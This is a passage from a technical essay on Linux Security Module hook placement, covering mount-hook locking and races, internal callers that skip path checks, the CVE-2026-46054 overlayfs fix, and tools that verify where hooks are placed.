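The other problem was that hooks covered the mount calls unevenly. Newer system calls divide mounting into steps, such as creating a context for the file system, setting its options and attaching the finished mount. In July 2025, Christian Brauner, who helps maintain the kernel's file-system layer, named eight of these calls in a thread about an earlier patch of Liu's, *[RFC] vfs*. Two of the eight only report on mounts. He thought security modules supervised basically nothing in the newer interface. That is slightly too strong, because `move_mount`, which attaches or moves a mount, had its own hook. But a program could also move a mount through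 the old call, so two hooks in different places covered the same operation.

Al Viro, another file-system maintainer, complained more harshly, in a passage that Moore quotes, that the old hook made no sense in terms of the operations that programs request. Viro writes that whenever he had asked what the hook meant, LSM developers had just demanded the raw arguments of the system call. He would now accept only changes that gave the file-system code better-defined hooks to call. Moore, who maintains LSM, was willing to restructure any hook but had no time to redesign this one himself.

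Liu had wanted a smaller change that would let modules get the resolved source of a bind mount. Brauner advised him to list the existing hooks, work out what each could effectively control, and then propose replacements that covered the newer calls without breaking existing modules.

### On either side of the lock

The kernel protects the arrangement of mounts with a lock called the namespace semaphore. If the lock is taken, a thread that needs it sleeps until it is free. A mount namespace is the set of mounts that a group of programs sees, and each container usually has its own. All mount namespaces share the lock, which is declared once for the whole kernel in the source code at codebrowser.dev. Brauner explained that a mount in one namespace may propagate to others, so the kernel has to order such changes across all namespaces.

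`lock_mount()` takes the semaphore and determines where a new mount will go. Until then, another process can put a mount on top of the requested mount point, in which case `lock_mount()` uses the topmost mount instead. A hook placed before this function may therefore check a mount point that the kernel won't use, while a hook placed after it would run while mount operations across the whole system wait. Liu concluded that `do_loopback()`, the function that makes bind mounts, had no good place for a hook without major changes to the locking. He wondered whether a hook could go inside `lock_mount()`.

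Brauner wanted as few hooks as possible to run while the semaphore was held. A module that enforces rules about directories may have to walk from the mount point up to the root to find the mount point's location. He imagined 1,000 containers making bind mounts at once, each requiring a walk through 100,000 directories. If one step took 100 nanoseconds, each check would take 10 milliseconds, and the last container would wait about 10 seconds for its turn.

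If each check holds a lock for *h* seconds, at most 1/*h* operations can pass through that lock per second. For a 10-millisecond check, the limit is 100 operations per second. With a single lock, this limit applies to all mounts on the machine combined, whereas with a lock for each file it would apply to each file.

Liu replied that a poorly designed module can always bring a system down and that its owner has to prevent this. A module could stop walking after a fixed number of steps and refuse the mount. Brauner answered that the scope of the lock matters a great deal. A slow check under an inode's lock delays only the threads that need that inode, but one under the namespace semaphore blocks every mount event on the system, and even a program that reads a process's list of mounts can get stuck. One hook, for file-system statistics, already ran under the semaphore, and he tolerated it only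 because its checks were certain to be fast.

He thought a design with no hooks under the semaphore would be ideal for everyone, if it could also handle another process covering the mount point.

### Versions 5 and 6

Liu proposed the redesign as a topic for LSF/MM/BPF 2026, a conference of kernel developers. Liu (2026), in *[LSF/MM/BPF TOPIC] Refactor LSM hooks for VFS mount operations*, lists reducing competition for locks, especially the namespace semaphore, as a key consideration. He posted the first version of the redesign in March and the fifth on 28 May.

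Version 5 replaced the old hook with one hook for each of the six operations. For bind mounts and moves, modules received the source as a resolved path instead of looking up its name again, which closed the gap for the source. Liu says that AppArmor, SELinux, Landlock and Tomoyo otherwise kept their existing behaviour. But in Liu (2026), in *[PATCH v5 7/8] vfs*, the checks for bind mounts and moves still ran before the kernel locked the destination, so the gap remained open for the mount point.

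Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH v5 7/8] vfs*, objected on 17 June that after the lock was taken, the path might lead to a different mount from the one the module had checked. Liu was surprised, because he thought they had agreed at the conference to put the hooks before the semaphore so that modules could defend against denial-of-service attacks on it. Brauner called this a misunderstanding and said he had only described a trade-off. He wrote that the hooks in their current place were "meaningless from a security perspective".

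His example uses two dentries, the kernel's records of names in directories. With the correction that Brauner sent the next day, it runs as follows:

1. The policy allows mounting on `dentry_a` and forbids mounting on `dentry_b`.
2. A process requests a mount on `dentry_a`. The module checks that destination and allows it.
3. Before the kernel takes the lock, another process mounts `dentry_b` on top of `dentry_a`.
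4. The kernel takes the lock, finds `dentry_b` on top and attaches the new mount there, which the policy forbids.

Liu agreed to move the check and expected the change to be easy. In version 6, posted on 6 July (Liu (2026), in *[PATCH v6 7/8] vfs*), the checks on bind mounts and moves run after the kernel has locked and pinned the mount point, so it will use only that mount point. The patch builds the destination for the module from this pinned record and no longer passes on the caller's path.

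| Operation in version 6 | What the module receives | Namespace semaphore held during the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Bind mount | The resolved source, the pinned destination and whether to include mounts below the source | Yes |
| Move | The resolved source, the pinned destination and the mount that ends up on top | Yes |
| Set a sharing group | The source and target mounts, through the hook for moves | Yes |
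| New mount | The parsed options, the caller's path to the mount point and the original flags and data | No |
| Remount | The parsed options, the path to the mount and the original flags and data | No |
| Reconfigure | The path to the mount, its new flags and the original flags | No |
| Change propagation type | The path to the mount and the propagation flags | No |

The hook for moves receives a third mount because Linux can insert a mount beneath an existing one. Brauner had pointed out that version 5 didn't pass this option to modules, although it completely changes how the mounts relate, and that a policy might depend on all three mounts. The check also moved to functions further inside the kernel that handle requests from both the old and the newer call. Moore (2026), in *[PATCH v2 1/7] lsm* had asked in May whether the check belonged there, since removing the two old hooks might otherwise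 leave a route unchecked. The hook still covers both moving a mount and setting its sharing group, which determines the other mounts it exchanges changes with. The module receives the same kinds of arguments for both operations.

Three of the four checks outside the semaphore are less exposed to Brauner's objection. Remounting, reconfiguring and changing the propagation type all act on the mount that the path already identifies, so a new mount on top doesn't redirect them. But the check on a new mount receives the caller's path before the kernel locks the mount point to attach the file system. Another process could cover the mount point in between, so Brauner's example seems to apply to new mounts as well. Liu's patch doesn't explain why this check stayed outside the semaphore. One possible reason is that it also examines the options, which the kernel has to do before it opens the file system,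 and opening can be slow. A separate check on the destination could still run under the lock.

Version 6 also lets one of the newer calls change the properties of a mount without passing any hook. The old hook never covered that call either. Vargas (2026), in *[PATCH v5 7/8] vfs*, had pointed out the gap and offered to write the missing checks.

On 23 July, Liu (2026), in *[PATCH v6 0/8] lsm*, asked Brauner and the other developers whether the new version met their concerns. Searches of mailing-list archives through late August found no reply, seventh version or merge, so the redesign was apparently still a proposal then.

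### The argument for holding the lock

Brauner's case for checking a bind mount under the semaphore has four premises:

1. A rule about mounting can depend on the mount point, and the one that matters is the one the kernel finally uses.
2. Until a thread holds the semaphore, another process can cover the requested mount point.
3. Once the thread holds the semaphore, the kernel uses whichever mount is then on top.
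4. While the thread holds the semaphore, nobody else can change the arrangement of mounts, because every such change needs the same lock.

A check made after the kernel takes the semaphore and before it attaches the mount therefore applies to the mount point that the kernel will use. An earlier check may apply to a different mount point, unless the kernel confirms afterwards that the mount point has not changed.

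The fourth premise is true only of mounts. Someone can still change the permissions on the source directory during the check, or rename a directory higher up the path. AppArmor and Tomoyo match path names, so a rename can affect their checks as much as a new mount can. The semaphore closes the gap that Brauner described, but not these smaller ones.

The denial-of-service objection is that, even if these premises are true, the fix may be worse than the race, because a race affects one mount while a stuck semaphore affects the whole machine. Brauner gave this less weight in 2026 than he had the year before, writing that if a module does something stupid, the maintainers tell it to stop. His two positions are compatible, because in 2025 he wanted the hooks off the semaphore only if someone could also handle the race, and version 5 did not handle it.

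His reply works better for SELinux and AppArmor than for the small programs that administrators attach to hooks through the BPF LSM. The kernel's maintainers review SELinux and AppArmor and can reject a slow check, but they don't review the BPF programs, which can be just as slow. Liu's cap on the number of steps would limit the delay there too, but a check that exceeded the cap would end in a refusal, so a legitimate mount deep in a directory tree would fail.

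The other objection is deadlock, in which a thread waits for something that can never happen. Suppose a module looks up a path name while its thread holds the semaphore, and the path leads to an automount, a directory where the kernel mounts a file system when someone first enters it. That mount needs the semaphore, so the thread would wait for a lock it already holds, and every later mount on the machine would wait behind it. Brauner mentioned automounts as one way this could happen. He thought deadlocks were even easier to cause under the mount lock, a second lock the kernel uses for mounts.

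Such mistakes can be hard to spot in the source code. In January 2026, an automated kernel tester reported one that had nothing to do with security hooks. syzbot (2026), in *[syzbot] [fs?] possible deadlock in put_mnt_ns*, describes a thread that took the namespace semaphore while opening a new mount namespace, then tried to take it again several function calls later, in a step that releases a namespace. A developer who read only the first function would see nothing wrong. Someone writing a security module may likewise call a harmless-looking kernel function without knowing which locks it takes.

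In version 6, a module receives objects that the kernel has already resolved, so it has less need to look up names. This makes deadlock less likely, but a module can still look up a name.

### What a check under a lock may not do

Three restrictions follow for any check that runs while its thread holds a widely shared lock.

A check made while a lock is held must not wait for anything slow or uncertain, such as a network reply, a disk that may not respond or a person. The manager's approval of the `publish_file` call took five minutes, and if the document store held a lock on its access lists for that long, nobody could change them. Waiting is worse when the program that must reply needs the same lock. If a security module sends a query to an ordinary program while the list of mounts is locked, and that program has to read the list before it answers, each waits for the other.

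An access check that runs while a lock is held must not take the same lock again, even through a function it calls. It also must not take a second lock whose holder could be waiting for the first.

A check that runs while a lock is held needs an upper bound on its running time for every input, including inputs from an attacker. A bound on the average is not enough. For example, if the check walks up the directory tree to the root, a user who can create directories can make that walk as long as the file system allows.

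FreeBSD has similar rules for its MAC framework, which connects security modules to the kernel much as LSM does on Linux. According to its manual, kernel code that requests a check should generally hold suitable locks on each subject and object that it passes to the module, so that the module can read them. For a file, this is often the lock on its vnode, the kernel's record of that file. DragonFly BSD's manual has the same text and adds that the caller must keep a valid reference to the object throughout the "(potentially lengthy)" call. Most of these locks protect much less than Linux's namespace semaphore does, so a lengthy call delays fewer threads.

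FreeBSD also advises that the framework's modules take only leaf locks during a check, meaning locks that a thread never holds while taking another. It adds that a module should generally release its own locks before calling another part of the kernel, because it might otherwise take locks in the wrong order or take one twice. Modules also can't assume that they may modify an object or its label, because the caller generally holds the locks needed to read them but not always those needed to modify them.

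Whether a check may sleep depends on where the kernel calls it. According to a commit message in fizz.buzz's copy of the source, developers decided whether each call could sleep and used a no-sleep variant where it could not. A FreeBSD source comment explains that this variant is for places where the kernel may already hold locks. The kernel protects the list of active modules with different locks for calls that may sleep and calls that may not.

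Linux marks hooks in a similar way for BPF programs, but Liu (2026), in *[PATCH v6 1/8] lsm*, lists all six new hooks as ones in which a program may sleep, including the two that run under the namespace semaphore. The kernel permits a thread to sleep while it holds a semaphore, but an administrator's program that sleeps in one of those two hooks can hold up every mount on the machine. The comment documenting the hook for moves mentions the semaphore, but the one for bind mounts doesn't. The kernel's rules for new hooks require developers to document any special considerations for the modules behind them, and a system-wide lock is surely one.

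FreeBSD's developers also considered that the set of active policy modules can change while the system runs. A check that used half of the old set and half of the new one would enforce neither policy. The FreeBSD handbook describes a counter that goes up when a check begins and down when it ends. A thread that needs to add or remove a module sleeps until the count allows the change. The counter was slow and behaved badly when many threads used it at once, so the developers replaced it with the two kinds of lock.

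### Changing a private copy

A kernel can avoid holding a shared lock during the check if it prepares the change where nobody else can reach it. Linux does this for credentials, which record a program's user identity and privileges. When a program requests a different user identity, the kernel goes through these steps:

1. It copies the program's current credentials with a function called `prepare_creds()`.
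2. It makes the requested change in the copy.
3. It passes the old and new credentials to the security modules.
4. If a module refuses, the kernel discards the copy with `abort_creds()`. Otherwise `commit_creds()` puts the copy in place of the old credentials.

According to comments in OpenBMC's copy of the kernel source, the first step is there because code should generally not modify a program's credentials directly. Other threads continue to use the old credentials until the last step, so they never encounter a half-finished or unapproved change. The module's check can be slow because nothing is waiting for a lock on the copy. If the module refuses the change, the old credentials stay in force, which Garfinkel found to be a risk if the program ignores the error.

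This is simple because a thread can change only its own credentials, so no other thread can replace the original while the thread prepares its copy. If two threads copied the same shared list and each changed its copy, the second to commit would erase the first one's change. To prevent that, the kernel would have to check at the commit that the original hadn't changed, or take a lock. The kernel also has to keep the old version in memory until every thread has finished reading it.

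The mount hooks use part of this idea. For a new mount or a remount through the old call, the kernel reads the options into its own context before the module checks them, so nobody else can alter them during the check. The options take effect only afterward. But a private copy of the mount point would soon be out of date, because other programs can change the arrangement it belongs to at any time.

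### Checking without waiting, then trying again

During path lookup, the kernel follows a path name from directory to directory. This happens so often that locking each directory would slow the whole machine, so Linux starts in a fast mode that takes no locks on the directories. The kernel reads a version counter for each directory entry and later compares it with the current value. If the two differ, the entry has changed, and the kernel does not rely on what it read.

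A thread may not sleep in the fast mode, so the kernel signals to the security module that its check must not block. The module can allow the access, refuse it or, if it cannot decide without waiting (to read a file's label from disk, for example), return a special error, `ECHILD`. After an `ECHILD`, the kernel switches to a slower mode, in which it holds references to the directories so they cannot disappear while the thread sleeps, and runs the check again. If the directories have changed in the meantime, it restarts the whole lookup in that mode. Before the kernel reports a refusal from the fast mode, it also confirms that the directory is still the one the module checked.

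The kernel must handle the special error separately from permission and refusal. If it treated the error as permission, any access that needed a slow check would go through unchecked. If it treated the error as a refusal, programs would receive errors at random, depending on which labels were in memory.

Mounting could use a related method. The kernel would run the check, take the semaphore, and then compare the pinned mount point with the one the module had checked. If they differed, it would release the semaphore and start again. Only the quick comparison would run under the lock, so the design would keep hooks off the semaphore and still handle the race, as Brauner wanted in 2025. Liu's fifth and sixth versions don't use this method. The comparison would have to include both the mount and the directory, because a path that the rules forbid can lead to the same inode, as Noack's example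 of swapped directories showed.

Repeating the check has drawbacks. Let *q* be the chance that someone changes the mount point during one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the kernel needs 1/(1 − *q*) attempts on average, and the chance that *n* in a row fail is *q*ⁿ. If *q* is 1 per cent, three failures in a row happen about once in a million mounts. An adversary who changes the mount point every time can bring *q* close to 1 and keep the loop running, so the kernel must limit the number of attempts. When it reaches the limit, it can either refuse the mount or run the check under the semaphore. The module must also work correctly when it runs several times for a single request. If it writes a log entry for each decision, the log will show approvals for mounts that never took place.

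## Operations that the system starts itself

Even a check that runs at the right moment and under the right lock doesn't cover operations that bypass it. Suppose the document store has an outer function, `handle_publish()`, for requests from agents. It reads the file's label and the folder's list of readers, applies the company's rule, and then calls an inner function, `place_file()`, to write the file. The store also has a nightly job that publishes finished reports. The job already has the file and the folder, with no request to parse, so its programmer had it call `place_file()` directly. The job therefore publishes reports without checking them against the company's rule.

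The job is an internal caller, meaning code inside the system that starts a sensitive operation without going through the entry point for outside requests. Programmers usually add internal callers for ordinary engineering reasons. An outer function parses text, looks up names and prepares error messages for a client. Code that already holds the objects needs none of this, so programmers have it call the inner function directly. If the access check is in the outer function, the new caller skips it.

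### Path hooks and inode hooks

Linux developers have argued since 2009 about a case in which the system starts operations itself. The kernel's virtual file system (VFS), the layer between system calls and the individual file systems, has helper functions such as `vfs_mkdir()` and `vfs_rename()` that make changes to directories. The Linux Security Modules (LSM) hooks that SELinux relies on are inside these helpers. They pass SELinux an inode, and it decides by the inode's label, so it doesn't need the file's path.

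AppArmor and Tomoyo, whose rules match path names, need two things to work out a full path: the dentry, which gives the file's position within its own file system, and the mount, which shows where that file system sits in the directory tree. The helpers did not receive the mount. In December 2008, Takeda, in *introduce new LSM hooks where vfsmount is available*, therefore added eight path-based hooks to the functions that call the helpers, where the kernel still knew the mount. With these hooks, the kernel creates a directory for a program in four steps:

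1. It resolves the path of the parent directory, which yields a mount and a dentry.
2. It calls the path hook, `security_path_mkdir()`.
3. It calls `vfs_mkdir()`.
4. Inside `vfs_mkdir()`, it calls the inode hook and then has the file system create the directory.

Kernel code that calls `vfs_mkdir()` itself starts at the third step, so it goes through the inode hook but skips the path hook. Takeda's patch also shows how much this arrangement depends on each caller, since the hook for creating files had to go in three places, including the networking code for named Unix sockets.

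David Howells noticed the gap three months later, while working on FS-Cache, which keeps local copies of files from network file systems. His code needed to create directories and enlarge files. In *Are path-based LSM hooks called from the wrong places?* (Howells, 2009), he observed that the helpers he was calling ran the inode hooks but left the path hooks to their callers. He could have used the system-call functions instead, but he expected that he would have to generate a full path name for every call, which would have been slow.

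Takeda (2009), replying to Howells, explained that Al Viro had advised keeping the helpers unaware of mounts. The path hooks were for modules that work with path names, especially Tomoyo, and Takeda had not meant them to cover everything the inode hooks cover. Viro (2009), in the same thread, wrote that code which starts from an inode has no path name. He asked whether Howells wanted the path checks to apply and, if so, to which path, since the path can differ between namespaces.

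Howells (2009) replied to Viro that his cache code had a mount, although the kernel's NFS server and eCryptfs might not. The SELinux checks had to apply to his cache, so he thought Tomoyo's probably should too. He considered splitting the system-call function so that internal code could skip the path lookup and still run the security checks.

Ten years later, Amir Goldstein was looking for places where the kernel could report changes to files before they happened. Goldstein (2019), in *fanotify and LSM path hooks*, named four parts of the kernel that call `vfs_rename()` themselves:

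- cachefiles, which stores FS-Cache's data on a local disk
- eCryptfs, which encrypts files and keeps them in another file system
- overlayfs, which presents several directories as one
- nfsd, the NFS server, which gives other machines access to files

Only cachefiles called the path hook first. Goldstein wrote to Jan Kara that the same was true of the other path hooks and that somebody should fix it. Kara had no strong opinion, but thought that hooks the kernel didn't use everywhere were easier to avoid.

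At least part of the gap was still there in 2026. eCryptfs, overlayfs and nfsd can be built as loadable modules, which can call only the functions that the kernel exports. In his review, *lsm: move inode IS_PRIVATE checks to individual LSMs*, Schaufler (2026) quotes a February 2026 patch that shows which path hooks the kernel exported. It exported the hooks for creating directories and for deleting and renaming files. The three modules could not directly call the hooks for removing directories or for creating symbolic and hard links, because the kernel did not export them. It did export the rename hook, which cachefiles needs, so it is unclear whether Goldstein's own example still held.

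### Whether internal callers should pass the check

Complete mediation requires access checks on operations the system starts itself, including recovery and maintenance. Internal code also often has broad authority and acts on other people's material, so it can easily become a confused deputy, a problem Norm Hardy described under that name in 1988. Suppose a nightly job publishes whatever is in a queue, and an employee is allowed to add files to the queue but not to publish the forecast. If the employee adds the forecast, the job publishes it using the job's own rights.

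A check on the job would not necessarily prevent this. If the store checks whether the job may write to the Sales folder, the check will pass, because the job's purpose is to publish. The store has to check the permissions of the employee who filled the queue, or apply a rule about the file and the folder that holds for everybody. Complete mediation is therefore only part of the remedy, because the check also needs the right subject.

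Developers who leave internal callers unchecked can argue that someone has already authorized the request. For example, when a program renames a file in an overlay, the path hook checks the path that the program sees. Overlayfs then renames the file in the underlying directory, where a second path check would apply to a path the program never asked for.

This works for overlayfs and eCryptfs, which act on system calls made on the same machine, but not for nfsd. A request to rename a file on an NFS server arrives over the network. No program on the server makes a system call for the rename, so a later path check would not repeat an earlier one. The omission in nfsd is therefore harder to defend than the others, though Goldstein's list treats them alike.

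The subject on record may also be the wrong one to check. When a program reads a file from a network file system, the cache may have to create a directory on the local disk. The program itself has no reason to write to the cache. If the kernel checked the program's right to create that directory, either the read would fail or the administrator would have to let every such program write to the cache. Granting that access would be worse than skipping the check, because any of those programs could then tamper with the cached copies.

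In *fanotify and LSM path hooks*, Viro (2019) objected to the LSM path hooks because the same file system can appear in any number of places, and a given namespace may show some of them or none. He rejected Goldstein's word "bypassed" for the hooks and called them "inapplicable and deeply flawed in general".

How far this applies depends on the caller. Howells had a mount, and Goldstein's 2021 proposal assumed that nfsd could also supply the actual path. For overlayfs, eCryptfs and cachefiles, the proposal built the path from a private mount belonging to the kernel code that uses it. That path is well defined, but administrators write rules for the paths that programs use, so their rules may not match it. The path hook could then run on every rename and still protect very little.

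A hook on internal operations can also trigger itself. Goldstein later worked on a tracker that records every change to a file system and keeps its records in an overlayfs layer. He kept overlayfs's own writes to that layer from calling the tracker's hooks, because each record would otherwise have caused another record.

The objections about the subject and the path are good reasons not to copy the outer check into every internal caller, but they do not show that the operation should go unchecked. All four of Goldstein's callers used a helper that contains an inode hook, so SELinux could check these renames by label, while AppArmor and Tomoyo were not called for three of them. An administrator who relies on path rules has to know which services on the machine can change files without being checked against those rules.

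### One action on two files

A 2026 fix to SELinux had to settle which subject to check against which file on overlayfs. Containers often use overlayfs to combine a shared read-only directory with a private one for changes. When a program opens a file in the combined directory, the kernel works with two files. The program sees the user file, and overlayfs opens a backing file in whichever underlying directory holds the data.

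In this arrangement, SELinux requires the program to have the right to access the user file and whoever mounted the overlay to have the right to access the backing file, according to the description in Debian's *CVE-2026-46054*. If SELinux checked only the program, someone who could mount an overlay could use it to expose files they may not read themselves. If SELinux checked only the mounter, every program that could reach the overlay would share the mounter's access to the backing files.

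SELinux did not fully enforce the rule for two operations, `mmap()` and `mprotect()`. `mmap()` maps a file into a program's memory, so the program can read or write the file by reading or writing that memory. `mprotect()` changes what the program may do with memory it already has, for example from read-only to read and write. Both need a check, because otherwise a program with permission only to read a file could map it and then make the memory writable.

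According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46054*, a local attacker could bypass the security policy and access files in an overlay without authorization. OSV's *CVE-2026-46054* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10. An attacker would need an account on the machine but no special privileges. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-46054* (2026), appeared on 27 May.

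Paul Moore posted the first version of the repair in March. Moore (2026), in *Fix incorrect overlayfs mmap() and mprotect() LSM access controls*, kept SELinux's rule and added a hook for the backing file. In the fourth version, Moore (2026), in *lsm: add backing_file LSM hooks*, has the kernel map a file from an overlay as follows:

1. The existing hook checks the program against the user file.
2. Overlayfs replaces the user file with the backing file in the kernel's record of the mapping.
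3. The kernel switches temporarily to the mounter's credentials.
4. The new hook, `security_mmap_backing_file()`, checks those credentials against the backing file. It also receives the user file.
5. If the module allows the operation, the kernel maps the backing file, still with the mounter's credentials.

The second step caused the difficulty with `mprotect()`. When a program makes that call, the record of the mapping points only to the backing file, so a module cannot find the user file to check the program's access to it. The backing file could not hold a reference to the user file, because each would then keep the other in memory forever. Moore's first version stored a stand-in for the user file. The fourth version gives each module storage attached to the backing file, and the module copies what it will need about the user file there when the kernel sets up the backing file.

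This brings back a small check-to-use gap. If an administrator changes the label on the user file after a program has opened it, a module that copied the old label may keep using it for later `mprotect()` calls. The hook's documentation says modules should save any important facts at the start but doesn't discuss changes to them.

The new hook also depends on its callers. Overlayfs maps its files through a function for backing files, so Moore could put the hook there once. EROFS, a read-only file system, has a separate function for mapping files that share data, so he had to add another call there. That function doesn't switch credentials first, so the hook runs with a different subject. Any other file system with its own mapping function will need its own call to the hook.

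The flaw also affected older kernels, and Cai's *Fix CVE-2026-46054* brings the repair from the maintained 6.12 series to openEuler's kernel, which is based on Linux 6.6. Goldstein and Brauner were among the reviewers of the original patch, so file-system developers agreed to the placement before the patch was merged.

### Checking inside the inner function

If the check is in the inner function, an internal caller cannot skip it by accident. If the checks were in the callers instead, the eight path hooks of 2008 and Goldstein's four internal callers would leave developers with up to 32 extra hook calls to maintain, and more to remember for every new caller. Hooks in the inner functions would require only one call per operation, although each function must then receive everything that its check needs.

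AppArmor's developers tried this for path names. *Pass nameidata2 to vfs_rename()*, an undated patch by Gruenbacher in the project's repository, passes the mount to the helper along with the dentry. The patch also had to change eCryptfs and nfsd, because each caller has to supply the mount.

Goldstein returned to the idea in 2021 for file-change notifications, which also need a mount. He proposed three ways to pass one to `notify_change()`, the helper that changes a file's attributes: an optional mount, a required mount, or a full path in place of the dentry. In *fsnotify path hooks*, Viro (2021) found only the full path more or less tolerable. He wanted to know which mount each caller would use, and ruled out combining a mount from one file system with a dentry from another. An optional mount would have been the easiest to introduce, but a module that receives no mount has no path to check,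 so the old gap would remain in the new function.

Inner functions also tend to run while the kernel holds locks, which restricts what a check can do. Goldstein gave up the LSM hooks for his tracker in 2020 because the tracker had to run before the caller took any file-system locks. Kara asked whether the kernel might then change a different object from the one the hook had reported. Goldstein replied that the tracker only needed to record which directory might change, and that it identified the directory by a permanent identifier. A tracker can tolerate recording a change that never happened, but an access check fails if it examines the wrong object.

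### Naming the unchecked variant

Some internal code can reasonably skip an access check, for example when its caller has just performed the same check. Developers can provide a second version of the function that omits the check, with a name that makes the omission clear. The checked version keeps the ordinary name, and reviewers can search the source code for every use of the unchecked one.

Neil Brown has been adding pairs like this to the VFS in *Create and use APIs to centralise locking for directory ops* (2025). *VFS/nfsd/ovl* (Brown, 2025) describes a pair for renaming: `start_renaming()` checks the permission to search the directories involved, and `__start_renaming()` omits this check. Nfsd and overlayfs use the checked version. The system-call path uses the unchecked one, because the kernel has already resolved the directories and would only repeat the check. Internal callers therefore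 get the extra check, which is the reverse of the arrangement with the path hooks.

Other functions in the series end in `_noperm`, such as `start_creating_noperm()`. A follow-up series from February 2026, which syzbot (2026) lists among its tests, changes `purge_old()`, a clean-up function in nfsd, to call `start_removing_noperm()`. The suffix is clearer than two underscores, which can mean several things in the kernel, but neither name prevents misuse. If a programmer later passes a name from an outside request to `purge_old()`, the unchecked call will look the same as it did when it was safe.

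Linux developers can also exempt an object from many of the LSM framework's hooks by marking its inode as private. The exemption applies whoever the caller is, and Takeda's path hooks had it from the start. The exemption suits objects that only the kernel uses, but the kernel also marks pidfds, file descriptors that let one program refer to another, as private, so security modules cannot control access to them through these hooks.

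The February 2026 patch that Schaufler reviewed would have moved the exemption into each module, so that a module could later choose to check pidfds. Schaufler objected that the pidfd code misused the internal mark and that developers should fix that code instead. Either fix requires someone to notice that ordinary programs can now use an object marked as internal.

### Passing on the requester's identity

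When an internal caller acts for someone else, it can pass that person's identity to the access check. This is the most direct protection against a confused deputy, because the check can then use the requester's rights as well as the deputy's. The overlayfs repair shows that the check may need both identities. If the kernel had checked both files against the program's rights alone, containers whose programs have no rights to the underlying directories would have stopped working.

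Every step between a request and the operation has to pass on the requester's identity. A queue makes this hard, because the operation may run hours after the request, and a job that stores only file names has no record of who requested it. Some operations, such as a scheduled nightly clean-up, have no requester. Each needs its own identity, with rights to the few objects it has to change.

The document store could combine these designs. Its programmers would move the company's rule from `handle_publish()` into `place_file()`, inside the transaction that does the write. They would also have the nightly job store the name of the employee who queued each file. `place_file()` would then apply the rule to the file and the folder for every caller, and check that the employee may publish the file and that the job may write to the folder. A restore from backup has to put files back exactly as they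 were, so it could use `place_file_unchecked()`, which only the restore program can call. The designers of an agent's harness need to make similar decisions if a subagent or generated code can call tools without returning to the main loop.

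## Finding checks that are missing or misplaced

Moving the company's rule into `place_file()` protects the Sales folder only if no other function in the document store writes to shared folders. A programmer can search a small program for such functions by hand. The Linux kernel is too large for that, and since 2002 researchers have built tools that test whether its checks are in the right places.

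For complete mediation, Zhang and colleagues require that on every path, a hook must run on an object before the kernel uses that same object. They tested this condition only on twelve controlled types of kernel data. A tool can test the condition by static analysis, which examines the source code without running it, or by runtime analysis, which records what a running kernel does.

### Labelling objects as checked or unchecked

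Zhang and colleagues based their static analysis on type qualifiers, which are extra labels on a variable's type. They used two labels, `unchecked` and `checked`, and verified them in C programs with a tool called CQUAL. Some functions accept either kind of file, but those that require a checked file don't accept an unchecked one. A missing hook therefore causes a type error, just as passing text to a function that expects a number would.

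The kernel has far too many variables for anyone to label by hand, so most of the work was automatic:

1. A modified compiler finds every local variable that holds an object of a controlled type, and a script labels it `unchecked`.
2. The compiler finds every function that accesses a field of an object it receives as a parameter, and a script labels that parameter `checked`.
3. After each hook, a script replaces the variable with a new one labelled `checked`. The new variable is necessary because CQUAL gives a variable the same label throughout a function.
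4. CQUAL follows the calls from function to function and reports an error wherever an unchecked variable reaches a parameter that requires a checked one.

With a separate label for each permission, the same method can test complete authorization.

One of the errors CQUAL found was exploitable and involved file locks, which programs use to coordinate access to a file. When a program requested a lock, the kernel looked up the file from its descriptor and ran the hook on it. The kernel then passed the descriptor, instead of the file, to an inner function that looked up the file again. Between the two lookups, another thread could make the descriptor refer to a different file, so a security module could approve a lock on one file while the kernel locked another. CQUAL reported the error because the second lookup put the file in a new variable that the hook had not checked.

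The kernel ran its own validation after the second lookup, so kernels without LSM did not have this flaw. Login programs lock a file that every user can read, so a lock on the wrong file could have affected more than the program that requested it. Later kernel releases fix the flaw.

The tool reported 524 type errors in four parts of Linux 2.4.9, 431 of them in networking. Most were false alarms. Many came from a few functions that only initialise an object or count the references to it, which requires no permission. The researchers identified these functions by hand and excluded them, which left 126 errors. Some warnings concerned operations that the kernel starts itself. For example, if a program crashes, the kernel checks access when it creates the file that receives the program's memory, but not when it later writes to that file.

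Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find only a couple of exploitable errors. This is good evidence that the hooks were mostly sound, but it isn't proof, because the method ignored global variables and could miss an error if the code took an object from a field of another structure and assigned it to a variable already labelled `checked`.

### Comparing recorded runs

In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) used recorded runs of the Linux kernel to work out which permissions each operation requires. They looked for operations that usually run after a certain check but occasionally run without it.

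Extra code compiled into Linux 2.4.16 recorded system calls, checks and accesses to controlled objects. The records identified the actual object, whichever variable held it. An analysis program then compared the records, using the basic rule that the same operation, in the same system call with the same inputs, should have passed the same checks whatever path the kernel took. A person examined the exceptions.

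One exception concerned the process that receives signals about a file's input and output. The kernel called a hook when a program set this process directly, but other requests could change the same field without calling the hook. Another exception was an old system call for changing a program's groups. Similar old calls convert their arguments and pass them to newer functions that contain hooks, but this one changed the groups itself and had no hook.

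The LSM developers patched all the anomalies except one, which static analysis had also found. The kernel can check each ordinary read of a file, but a program that has mapped the file into memory can keep reading it after losing permission. The developers decided that files that need a check on every read must not be mapped.

Runtime analysis covers only the code that runs. A standard set of performance tests reached about 20 per cent of the kernel. The standard C library no longer used the old call for changing groups, so the researchers had to write a special program to confirm that flaw. They would also have had trouble finding the file-lock error with runtime analysis, because ordinary programs don't redirect a descriptor during a call.

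The same three researchers published a fuller account of this consistency analysis in 2004. *Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha, 2005) describes the result, Vali, as a runtime tool that also has a static version. Neither version examines the code behind the hooks.

### Deriving where hooks belong

Ganapathy and colleagues wanted a tool that would place the hooks as well as test them. Their tool, TAHOE, starts with the source code of a kernel without hooks and of a security module:

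1. From the module's code, TAHOE works out which operations each hook authorizes and with which arguments.
2. From the kernel's code, it works out which operations each function performs.
3. For each kernel function that needs protection, it selects hooks that together authorize everything the function does.

For example, removing a directory involves searching the parent directory, writing to it and removing an entry. One SELinux hook authorizes the search and the removal, and another authorizes the write if the kernel calls it with the right argument. TAHOE therefore places both hooks before the function that removes the directory. Choosing the fewest hooks is a set-cover problem, for which no fast general method is known, so TAHOE uses a rule of thumb. Few hooks apply to any one function, so trying every combination would also be practical.

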